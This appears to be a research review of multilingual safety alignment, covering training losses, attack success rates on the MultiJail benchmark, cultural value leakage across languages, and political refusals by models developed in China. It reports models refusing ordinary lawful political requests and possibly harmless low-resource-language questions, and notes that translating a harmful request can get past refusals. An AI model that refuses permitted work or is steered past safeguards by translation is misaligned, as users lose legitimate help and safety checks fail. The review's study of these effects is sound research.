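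With only 100 pairs per language, MPO cut Llama's average ASR on MultiJail from 31.9% to 6.0%. The best of nine other training methods reached 11.5% with the same pairs. Zhao and colleagues count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so some of the improvement may come from answers that made more sense. This way of counting also explains why MPO seemed to do so little for Qwen2.5 7B, whose average ASR fell only from 37.6% to 30.3%. Its ASR in Swahili was still 92%, but this model often writes Swahili unrelated to the request.

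The paper justifies using a dominant language by saying that "safety guidelines are universal principles", citing the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. That fits the rule against forging deeds but is a poor description of a rule about cocktails, and the loss treats both the same way.

### Learning from the same model reading English

MPO still needs a safe and a harmful answer in every language. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, do without example answers altogether. Their method uses one model in two roles. As the "student", the model receives a harmful request in Bengali. As the "teacher", it receives the same Bengali request, an English version of it, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training changes only the student, and brings its prediction of each next token closer to the teacher's. The distance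 between the two predictions is

D = Σ s × log(s / t)

where s is the student's probability for a token, t is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the teacher gives the refusal 90% and the student gives it 20%, D is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. It falls to zero when the student also gives the refusal 90%. Qin and colleagues give extra weight to tokens on which the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, because a few words such as "I cannot" usually decide whether an answer is a refusal.

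Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested on MultiJail's ten languages. Llama's average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Llama's scores on general knowledge and maths held up. Qwen improved less, with its average ASR falling from 21.7% to about 10%. In one version of the method, its Swahili ASR was 64%, but 57 of those percentage points came from invalid answers and only 7 from harmful ones.

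When Qin and colleagues showed the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English version of the request, Llama's attack success rate fell only to 11.6%, and its score on a multilingual knowledge test dropped from 48% to 19%.

Under this method, the correct answer in Danish is whatever the frozen model would say after reading the request in English. If the model refuses the cocktail recipe in English, the student learns to refuse it in Danish, even though no annotator labelled the recipe harmful. The teacher is also given the Danish wording, so it could take Danish law into account, but the instruction to reason in English hardly encourages that. The method also assumes that the model is safest in English. The Grok models that gave fewer harmful answers in Bengali than in English might become less safe in Bengali if trained this way.

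### One stock refusal for every request on the list

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, use the simplest target. Each training example consists of the instruction "Please answer in Bengali", a harmful request in English, and a predefined refusal in Bengali. The loss is that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

loss = −log p(stock refusal in language L | "Please answer in L" + English request)

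The model learns to refuse harmful Bengali requests even though this training includes none. After training on 500 examples, made from 50 English requests and ten languages, Llama 3 8B's attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 10.9% to 0.2%, and an older DeepSeek model's fell from 22.4% to 0.9%.

Translating the requests as well as the refusals worked almost as well for safety, leaving Llama with an ASR of about 1%. But its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 47% to 25%, the level expected from guessing on four-option questions, compared with 44% after training with English requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's existing safety training, which already makes it tend to refuse the English requests, so the new examples change its weights less. Before any training, they also tested English requests that asked for answers in low-resource languages. Llama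 gave harmful answers to 13% of these, compared with 19% when the requests were also in those languages. Most of the weakness was therefore in producing refusals in low-resource languages, which fits the evidence that models can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

This loss treats the same refusal as the correct response to every request on the list, so someone who asks how to forge a lost deed would not learn that the land registry can replace it. The list comes from AdvBench, an English collection of harmful instructions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of safety often vary between countries and cultures, and leave the problem to later work.

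### A loss that treats every language alike

All three of these formulas give English a special role. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multilingual consistency loss that has no anchor. It needs the same prompt in several languages but no answers.

The model reads each version of the prompt, and the method takes the activations at the prompt's last token, normally from the final layer. A small learned transformation turns them into a shorter vector, which the method scales to length 1. It then stacks the vectors for all m languages side by side in a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values, σ₁ to σₘ, from largest to smallest. The largest measures how strongly the vectors line up along one common direction, and the others measure what is left over in further directions. If all the vectors lie on one line, every singular value except σ₁ is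 zero. The loss is

L_cons = −log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / (exp(σ₁/τ) + exp(σ₂/τ) + … + exp(σₘ/τ)) ]

where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between the singular values.

With two languages, the singular values depend only on the cosine similarity c between the two vectors. When c is zero or more, they are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). The table shows the loss at a temperature of 1.

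| Cosine similarity | σ₁ | σ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 1 (same direction) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.22 |

In the middle row, exp(1.22) is about 3.40 and exp(0.71) is about 2.03. The fraction is 3.40/5.43, or 0.63, and −log(0.63) is 0.47. The loss can't reach zero at this temperature, but it falls steadily as the angle between the two vectors shrinks. At a temperature of 0.2, which Bu and colleagues favour, the loss is 0.07 at a cosine of 0.5 and almost zero at a cosine of 1. Vectors that point in opposite directions would also get the lowest loss, since they lie on one line too. This did not happen in practice, and the vectors for all ten languages were highly similar after training.

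Swapping the English and Danish vectors leaves the singular values unchanged, so the loss is the same whichever language comes first. It pulls English towards Danish as well as Danish towards English. The anchor enters through the other half of the training objective:

total loss = main safety loss + λ × L_cons

The number λ sets the weight of the consistency loss. In the main experiments, the safety loss came from a form of preference training on 2,835 English prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safe and an unsafe English answer. These pairs teach the model to refuse harmful requests in English, and the consistency loss extends the refusals to the other languages. English is the anchor only because of the choice of safety data, although Bu and colleagues describe their method as aligning languages towards a strong anchor such as English. If Danes wrote and labelled the preference pairs,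 the same consistency loss could extend Danish judgements to English.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B show how much the second term adds. The table gives the share of safe answers to held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts.

| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Kurdish | Average, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 53% | 6% | 12% | 60% |
| English preference pairs | 99% | 71% | 7% | 17% | 66% |
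| English pairs and consistency loss | 99% | 95% | 93% | 97% | 96% |

Training on English pairs alone barely helped in Swahili and Kurdish. The consistency loss also helped in languages that were missing from the training data. Across five of these, including Korean and Thai, it cut the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 8.1% to 0.5%, compared with 3.6% for English pairs alone.

These MultiJail figures aren't comparable with those for MPO. Before any training, the same Qwen model had a Swahili ASR of 98% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments and 31% in Bu and colleagues', probably because only Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks.

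The gains in Swahili and Kurdish may also be less useful to speakers than they look. Bu and colleagues report that in low-resource languages the model often replied in English after training, and that it blocked harmful requests because it could not reliably interpret them. In another experiment they corrupted 30% of the translated prompts, and the share of safe answers stayed at about 97%. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates bad translations, but the model could equally have learned to refuse any prompt it can't reliably interpret in these languages. In that case it would refuse many harmless Kurdish questions too. Bu and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and their multilingual knowledge test doesn't include Kurdish.

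### When languages should get the same answer

Bu and colleagues define consistency as giving the same kind of answer, safe or unsafe, to the same request in every language. They measure it as the share of language pairs that agree, which rose from 50% to 97% for Qwen.

Equal behaviour across languages is the right goal for shared harms. A Kurdish speaker deserves as much protection from fraud as an English speaker, and a refusal gives little protection if someone can avoid it by translating the request. Equal behaviour also makes a model easier to check, because a test in one language then gives some evidence about how the model behaves in others.

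Full agreement between languages is the wrong goal where norms differ. In the example with 100 sensitive requests, a model that followed American norms in English and Danish norms in Danish would make the same choice to refuse or answer on only 75. Training it towards 100% agreement would mean applying one country's norms to the other 25 in both languages, and with English safety data those would be American norms.

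One reply is that language is a poor guide to which country's norms apply. An American student in Copenhagen may write in English, and a Danish speaker may live in Chicago. If an 18-year-old mentions living in Aarhus, every translation of the request mentions Aarhus, and a consistent model could give the cocktail recipe in all of them. A model can therefore respond the same way in every language and still follow different norms for different countries, provided that users say where they are. Most people don't, though, and then the language of the request is often the best clue to where they are, and a consistency loss trains the model to ignore it.

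The loss treats any difference between the model's vectors for a prompt and its translation as an error to remove, which is right only if the two texts mean the same thing. If a Danish prompt uses *vold* and its English version uses "violence", part of the difference may come from the Danish view that smacking counts as violence. Pulling the vectors together could erase a distinction that Danish speakers make and the model had learned correctly. Aligning the vectors more strictly can also make the model worse at other tasks. When Bu and colleagues penalised every difference in vector direction between pairs of languages, the share of safe answers rose from 96% to 98%, but the multilingual knowledge score fell from 53% to 46%.

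A developer could keep disputed questions out of the training data by applying the consistency loss only to prompts about shared harms. The training might still change how the model handles disputed prompts, such as those about cocktails or smacking, since it changed the model's behaviour in Korean and Thai without using any prompts in either language. The published tests can't show whether this happens, because GPT-4o graded the answers in every language against the same list of 14 harms and on whether they showed "globally acceptable values".

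### Why engineers choose English

Apart from the supply of English safety data, the main reason to choose English as the anchor is that models tend to be most capable in it, which gives the other languages more to learn from. When Zhao and colleagues used Bengali's reward gap as the target for Llama, the average ASR rose from 32% to 58%. Using Arabic's lowered it to 17%, still nearly three times the result with English. But English isn't always best. For Qwen2.5 7B, which is strong in both Chinese and English, the average ASR was 30% with a Chinese anchor and 36% with an English one. For the newer Qwen3 8B, Qin and colleagues found English slightly better.

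The clearest comparison of pivots comes from work on reasoning. He, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on worked solutions to 1,000 problems, each in ten languages. For every solution they averaged the model's predictions of the next token into one summary vector, then added a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = λ × (1 − cosine similarity between the pivot's summary and the other language's summary)

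Unlike the consistency loss, this penalty holds the pivot's summary fixed, so only the other language's summary changes. The table shows accuracy on primary-school maths problems.

| Training | English | French | Chinese | Swahili | Average, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 81.4% | 86.2% | 29.0% | 74.0% |
| Worked solutions, no pivot | 94.0% | 85.6% | 86.9% | 47.2% | 76.3% |
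| English pivot | 93.3% | 86.3% | 87.8% | 53.5% | 78.3% |
| Chinese pivot | 89.7% | 80.8% | 88.2% | 40.6% | 74.5% |
| French pivot | 84.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% | 36.8% | 72.9% |

Most of Swahili's improvement came from the worked solutions, which raised accuracy by 18 points without any pivot. The English pivot added another 6 points, while the Chinese and French pivots lowered accuracy by 7 and 10 points compared with using no pivot. Even in French, accuracy was higher with an English pivot than with a French one.

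He and colleagues suggest that a pivot works better when the model has learned stronger representations of it in pretraining. Their data may also favour English, since the solutions were originally in English and a model translated them into the other nine languages, so a French pivot was itself a translation. How English is used as the pivot also matters. When the researchers trained the model to answer non-English questions with English solutions, Swahili accuracy fell to 26.2%, below its level before training.

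These results measure competence, not whether a language's norms suit other people. An arithmetic problem has the same answer everywhere, so a pivot that makes the model better at solving it helps everyone. The legal drinking age differs between countries, and being good at arithmetic doesn't qualify a model to choose one. He et al. warn that an English-anchored space may carry "normative answers" into other languages, and that their benchmarks could not reveal this because every question in them has the same correct answer in all languages.

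## Which cultural answers and values carry over

A model might pick up much more than refusals from its anchor language. When someone asks in Greek for the emergency number, or in Hindi for feedback on a business plan, the answer depends on the model's defaults, which may also come from English. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in opinion surveys, real conversations and questions about everyday life.

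### How to test for a leak

A leak is an anchor default that appears in a target language and doesn't match the norms of that language's speakers. To show that training caused one, researchers need the model's answers in the target language before and after training, its answer in the anchor language, and the speakers' own answers. Training has caused a leak if both of these are true:

|answer after − anchor's answer| < |answer before − anchor's answer|

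|answer after − speakers' answer| > |answer before − speakers' answer|

The new answer is closer to the anchor's and further from the speakers'. Suppose researchers ask a model how far smacking a child can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In this invented example, the model's average answer in English is 5, and the average among Danes is 2.

| Danish answer before training | Danish answer after training | Result |
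|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | A leak, because the answer moved towards English and away from Danes |
| 8 | 6 | No leak, because the answer moved towards English but also towards Danes |
| 5 | 5 | No leak from this training, though English may have shaped the answer earlier |

The change from 8 to 6 is not a leak, but a researcher who checked only whether the Danish answer moved towards English would mistake it for one. The 5 predates this training, so someone who looked only at the final answer would wrongly attribute it to the training.

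Researchers also need a comparison model that gets the same amount of training in another language, because any training can change a model's answers. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, trained mT5, an older multilingual model, on text in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian. They then tested it in 13 languages on 237 statements from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. After training on passages from the Bible or the Quran, between 9% and 43% of the model's answers changed. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. If the researchers had trained the model only on Russian, they could have mistaken changes that training in other languages also produced for Russian influence.

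After training in a single language, mT5's answers in the 13 test languages became very similar. Training on all four languages together kept the answers more distinct, and the differences between them were more like those between real countries. But the answers matched the surveys poorly throughout.

### Tuning can change the anchor's own defaults

An anchor language's defaults can also change. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Mistral models before and after fine-tuning and preference training, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Its agreement score is 100% when a model's probabilities for the possible answers exactly match a country's responses.

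Before this training, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans. Afterwards, it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The gap in favour of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points compared with Jordanians, and from 1.4 to 3.1 points compared with Chinese people, but changed little compared with Germans and Australians. The other models followed similar trends. Ryan and colleagues did not compare prompt languages in this test, so the results show that the models' defaults changed, but not whether the change carried over to other languages.

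Ryan and colleagues also found a bias that did not spread from a reward model to the model trained with it. The reward model used to train Starling ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2023 poll, with a correlation of 0.85. But Starling's own rankings resembled those of other models built on the same base model. The researchers suggest that Starling's training included few questions about countries, so the reward model had little chance to affect its opinions of them. A bias in the norm source may therefore reach only the subjects that the training covers.

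### Local answers lost as languages converge

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) comes closest to a full test for leaks, though it concerns local knowledge rather than moral judgements. Han and colleagues distinguish universal questions, such as what percentage of the body is water, from questions whose answer depends on where someone lives, such as the emergency number. A model should answer the water question the same way in every language, but give different emergency numbers in Greek and English, because Greeks call 112 and Americans call 911.

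Han and colleagues brought a model's languages closer together and measured how its accuracy changed on two tests. They call the change on Global MMLU, which tests general knowledge, "transfer" and the change on BLEnD, which asks about everyday life in different countries, "localization." They call a drop on BLEnD "cultural erasure."

BLEnD's questions normally name a country. Han and colleagues removed the name, so the model had to infer the country from the language alone. For each language, they counted only one country's answers as correct, using Spain's for Spanish and Algeria's for Arabic. A model that gave a typical Mexican or Egyptian answer would lose marks. This may be why the original model scored lowest on BLEnD in Spanish and Arabic, at about 40%, even though its Global MMLU score was higher in Spanish than in any of the other languages.

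The model was Gemma 3 12B, in the version that had only been through pretraining. Han and colleagues tried four ways of bringing its languages together:

- **Translated instructions:** They translated 6,000 English instructions and answers into Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic, then trained the model on all seven languages.
- **MidAlign:** They alternated that training with a loss that makes a sentence's activations in a middle layer more like those of its translation and less like those of other sentences.
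- **CLO:** They used a form of preference training that favours answers in the language of the question over the same answers in another language.
- **English steering:** They left the weights alone and added the average difference between English and other-language activations to a middle layer while the model was answering.

The MidAlign loss is

loss = −log [exp(cos(sentence, its translation)) / Σ exp(cos(sentence, candidate))]

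where cos is cosine similarity and the sum runs over the translations of all the sentences in the same training batch. If a sentence has a similarity of 0.9 with its own translation and 0.3 with the only other candidate, the fraction is 2.46/(2.46 + 1.35), or 0.65, and the loss is 0.44. Like the consistency loss, it rewards the model for treating translations alike, even when the right answer differs between countries.

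The table shows average accuracy in the six languages other than English.

| Method | Universal questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| English steering | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| Translated instructions | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| CLO | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| MidAlign | 61.2% | 45.0% |

On average, every method improved accuracy on universal questions and reduced it on local ones. CLO and MidAlign reduced accuracy on local questions more than they improved it on universal ones. The losses on local questions varied widely between languages. CLO cut accuracy by 7.2 points in Arabic but only 0.7 in Chinese, while MidAlign cut it by 6.1 points in Greek and 0.2 in Spanish.

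Han and colleagues checked whether English answers were replacing local ones, since a drop in accuracy could instead mean that training had damaged the model. They looked at the roughly 40% of BLEnD questions that offered an answer associated with the United States or Britain. As training went on, the model chose that answer more often under all three training methods. This shift towards the anchor's answers and away from local ones is what the test for a leak requires.

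The cause of the leak is less clear, because no comparison model was trained on conversations originally written in the other languages. The translated instructions came from English conversations, so the model may have learned English-speaking habits from their content. English steering used no such conversations and still lowered accuracy on local questions by 0.6 points, which suggests that moving activations towards English has a small effect of its own.

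The larger losses from CLO and MidAlign may also come from their learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, rather than from how strongly they align languages. Han and colleagues trained both at ten times the learning rate used for translated instructions alone. A fairer comparison would use several learning rates for each method and compare versions that gained equally on universal questions.

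A model that gives Greeks an American answer about daily life hasn't necessarily adopted American views on harm. But local facts can matter for safety, as when a model gives an American helpline number to a woman in Kolkata who has been threatened. The study also shows that a model can become worse at inferring a user's country from their language.

### How much steering recovers

Han and colleagues then tested whether the local knowledge was gone or only harder to reach. Using 100 BLEnD questions, they calculated the difference between the model's average activations with the country named and without it. Adding this difference to the model's activations while it answers a question pushes it towards local answers.

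The choice of layer made a large difference. In the model trained on translated instructions, adding the local direction at layer 20 of 48 raised accuracy on local questions only from 46.9% to 48.1%. Adding it at layer 28 raised that accuracy to 54.5% and left accuracy on universal questions almost unchanged. The local direction and the direction towards English are nearly perpendicular at layer 28, but at layer 20 they lie close to the same line, so a push along one also affects the other.

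Han and colleagues therefore proposed "surgical steering", which adds the English direction at layer 20 and the local direction at layer 28. The table shows its effect on local questions.

| Method | No steering | Local direction only | Surgical steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 55.3% | 55.4% |
| Translated instructions | 46.9% | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| CLO | 44.3% | 51.9% | 50.9% |

The CLO model evidently retained much of the local knowledge, since steering raised its score well above the original model's unsteered 47.6%. But steering helped the original model at least as much. The CLO model trailed it by 3.4 points before steering, 3.4 with the local direction alone, and 4.5 with surgical steering. Almost all the improvement came from the local direction, and adding the English direction made the CLO model slightly worse on local questions.

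Han and colleagues could not retrieve some cultural knowledge with this kind of steering. They conclude that alignment irretrievably destroys it, but their results don't establish this, because a different steering direction, or a prompt that names the country, might recover more. The method may also work less well outside BLEnD, because the local direction came from BLEnD's questions.

Steering also helped little in Arabic, where it raised the original model's accuracy on local questions by about 2 points, compared with 13 in Korean. Perhaps this is because Korean clearly suggests South Korea, while Arabic doesn't suggest Algeria in particular.

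Steering did not remove the preference for English answers either. Even the original model, when steered, chose the American or British option about 30% of the time on questions that included one. A model with around 55% accuracy that spread its mistakes evenly over three wrong options would choose each about 15% of the time.

### Claude's values in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, shows how a widely used model's defaults differ between languages. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, with about 5,000 for each combination of three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

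Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement and accuracy, appeared in each conversation. Anthropic then used a statistical method to find which values tend to appear together and summarised them as four axes. One runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution (guarding against risk and harm). The others run from warmth to rigour, from depth to brevity, and from candour about uncertainty to confident execution of the task.

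Claude showed the most caution in English and the most deference in Arabic. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language, humour and praise. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of how good it is.

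Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed, so the differences don't arise simply because Arabic speakers ask for different things or write more warmly. But users of different languages may also differ in age, profession and country, which Anthropic lists among the influences it has yet to study. The labels could also introduce differences. If Claude labels a routine polite phrase in Arabic as warm, an answer could score as warmer than an Arabic speaker would find it.

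The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values across conversations, so most of the variation lies outside them, where languages could differ more or hardly at all. The 15% is not the share of Claude's behaviour that language explains. Deference and caution, the axis most relevant to safety, was one of the two that varied least between languages.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused the differences or how many of them are desirable. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. If so, Claude's lower caution in Arabic could mean that the training transferred weakly, and Arabic speakers might get fewer useful warnings. Or Claude could be following Arabic conversational norms, and Arabic speakers might prefer the result. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare versions of Claude from before and after the relevant training, and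 ask Arabic speakers which answers they want.

### Comparing models with speakers' own views

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested three Gemma models and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine how a group of random people would respond to a topic, then compared the share in favour with real survey results. Five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

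A model's skill in a language did not reliably predict how well it matched local opinion. Gemma models matched it better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models matched Dutch opinion less well as their Dutch improved. How consistently a model answered the same question was a better predictor.

The lean towards American opinion in Danish is also hard to interpret. Opinions in most pairs of surveyed countries are highly correlated, usually between 0.7 and 0.95, while the best match between a model and any population was only about 0.4. Such a model fits both Danes and Americans poorly, so a slightly better fit with Americans is weak evidence that it has adopted their values.

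*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) covered far more countries but only one model, the older GPT-4o mini. Vicario and colleagues gave it 13 survey questions about whether acts such as taking a bribe, getting divorced or using political violence can be justified. The model saw the wording that interviewers had used in each language and answered every question ten times. For countries with several languages, such as Switzerland, they weighted the answers by how many people had taken the survey in each language.

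The model's answers varied considerably by language, but not in the way people's answers vary by country. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries and the rest of the world tended to shrink in the model's answers.

The pattern depended on the subject:

- **Honesty in public life:** The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare-dodging in almost every language, more strictly than people do.
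- **Personal morality:** People in different countries disagree widely about homosexuality, abortion and divorce, but the model's answers stayed close to the range typical of WEIRD countries.
- **Political violence:** People in nearly all the countries reject it, but the model's answers varied more between languages than people's answers vary between countries.

The method causes part of the shrinkage in differences between countries. Mexicans and Argentinians both took the survey in Spanish, so the model's answers for the two countries are identical however much their people disagree. But this can't explain the model's answers on political violence, which differed between languages even though the people who speak those languages hardly disagree on the question.

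### An anchor with values of its own

Surveys can also show whose values a model's answers reflect in its anchor language. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with averages from 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86), followed by those of the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States ranked 14th (0.77) and Libya last (0.28).

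On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, it rated the acceptability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a country's average could reach 10 only if every person surveyed chose 10, so anyone with firm views can easily fall outside the range. Pourdavood also chose the questions on which countries disagree most, and notes that an instruction to pick the "best" option may push Claude to the ends of a scale.

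Even with these limits, the results indicate that an English anchor need not carry American opinion. Pourdavood suggests that Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in training, pushes Claude's values beyond those of any population, but can't separate this from the effects of other training. On whether parents can be justified in beating their children, Claude chose "never". If it took the same view of smacking when answering in Danish, the Danish parent would probably get an answer that most Danes accept.

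Pourdavood also tested whether Claude adapts when people say where they are. Each of 55 requests for advice began with a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt", using 12 countries in turn. A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4 rated the values each answer implied. In the 11 countries with survey data, the rating stayed the same in about three-quarters of cases. Where it changed, it moved towards the country's survey answers 60% of the time.

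Stating a country in one short sentence, with no other clue, was therefore not a reliable way to get advice that fits local values. It might still work for a matter of law, such as the legal drinking age. Pourdavood changed the stated country but not the language, so the test also can't show whether Claude's values differ in Arabic.

Some of the Western lean in such studies may come from the questionnaires. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found this lean in models from American, European and Chinese developers, and even in AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic. It suggests that the usual test, ten survey questions in English, may be producing the result. But *PLURAL* (2026) cites other work that calls regional models "fluent but foreign", because they learn the local language and still reflect American values. Asking each model the same questions in its main language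 would help separate these explanations.

### Reading differences and similarities between languages

A model can give different answers in different languages and still have a leak. In the invented example, training moved the Danish answer on smacking from 2 to 4, which is further from what Danes think but still different from the English answer of 5. The differences Anthropic found therefore don't rule out an English influence on Claude's other languages.

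Differences between a model's answers in different languages are also poor evidence that it has adapted to local opinion. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position models treat as politically neutral changes with the prompt language. These changes did not correlate significantly with survey values on any of the 11 topics tested, although with only 16 languages the study could have missed a weak relationship. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared English prompts with local-language prompts for four societies. The local-language prompts produced more variation, but this brought the answers closer to the real differences between the societies in only two of the four models.

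Some variation is chance. The journalist Kelsey Piper put 15 questions to three chatbots in six languages for *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (Piper, 2025). When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently chose tolerance when asked in Chinese, which suggests that the difference in ChatGPT's answers was not cultural. Piper repeated each question only three times per language, so this was an informal test, but it shows how easily someone could invent a cultural explanation for a single answer.

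Apart from DeepSeek's caution about protests when asked in Chinese, most answers were similar in every language and more liberal than many speakers' own views. Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes reasoned in English before answering in the user's language, which might explain some of the similarity. But similar answers don't prove that values carried over from English, because the model may have learned the same view from texts in several languages.

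Giving similar answers in every language can also be good for users. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her, all three chatbots told her in every language that it was not her fault, and suggested where to find help. Piper argues that models are also right to support a daughter's education as much as a son's in every language, including those whose speakers often disagree. Under the test for leaks, training that produced such an answer could count as a leak in some countries. A developer who finds a leak must therefore decide whether to remove it. That decision is easy for local facts such as emergency numbers, since telling people in Greece to call 911 does not help them.

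## Political refusals in models developed in China

Most research on leaks concerns English and Western norms, and it is often unclear whether anyone chose the default. Models developed in China are a useful comparison because their norms come from a non-Western source, and some of its rules are public. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. Providers of services with a capacity for "social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

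Researchers have found evidence that the effects of these rules depend both on whether the prompt is in Chinese and on whether a Chinese company developed the model.

### Identical requests set in China and elsewhere

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. In half the requests, the user wanted to organise other people, for example for a petition or a strike, and in the rest the user wanted only to express an opinion, for example in a newspaper article. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

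| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Fictional place | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada, but directed the user to official channels for the same petition in China. These restrictions don't depend on the user writing in Chinese.

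The American models also refused more often when a request was set in China, and almost all of those refusals involved requests to organise people. The models may have refused because organising a protest is riskier for the user in China, or because they learned Chinese restrictions from their training text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Half of the requests supported a government policy and half opposed one. Even when the user supported the government, the Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise others, compared with 23.6% of requests to express an opinion. Liu and colleagues connect this to King and colleagues' earlier finding that censors on Chinese social media tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

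The models are less selective than those censors. They refused 42% of requests to express criticism, even though these involved no organising. In a separate test, three of the four models correctly recognised that 95% of such requests didn't involve organising anyone, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the refusals. Refusal patterns also differed between companies. Doubao refused requests to organise people far more often than requests to express an opinion, while DeepSeek refused both about equally often.

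### The same requests in English and Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. A request to organise people still raised the refusal rate by almost 30 percentage points, about as much as in English. But the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad fell from 62 points in English to 18 in Chinese. The gap alone doesn't show whether the models refused fewer requests about China or more requests about other countries.

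This is partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese. Deflections, such as heavily qualified answers or suggestions to use official channels, made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points, which is still only about half the gap in English. This count may be too harsh, because the coding rules already treated deflections that gave no help as refusals, so many of the remaining ones gave users some of what they had asked for.

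Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found larger differences between languages on sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Six of eight models answered factually in English but refused or steered when asked some of the questions in Chinese. Steering means promoting the Chinese government's account. An AI judge scored it from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

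| Model | Steering in Chinese | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.54 | 0% | 12.5% |
| GLM-4 | 1.08 | 0% | 18.8% |
| GLM-Z1 | 3.75 | 0% | 18.8% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 1.83 | 0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.33 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.83 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 (two sizes) | 5.00 | 0% | 0% |

The two Qwen3.5 models, which are not among the six, steered in both languages.

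The refusal rates aren't fully comparable, because the English set had 32 prompts, from neutral to provocative, while the Chinese set had 16, all accusatory or provocative. Qwen3-8B refused four prompts in each language. If all four English refusals were of harshly worded prompts, its behaviour didn't change with language. The first four models in the table are better evidence of a language effect, since they refused nothing in English, however harsh the wording. But each refused only two or three prompts in Chinese.

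Models developed in China also differed greatly from one another. Human reviewers coding Chinese-language answers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and in none of GLM-4's. Of GLM-4's answers, 88% were accurate.

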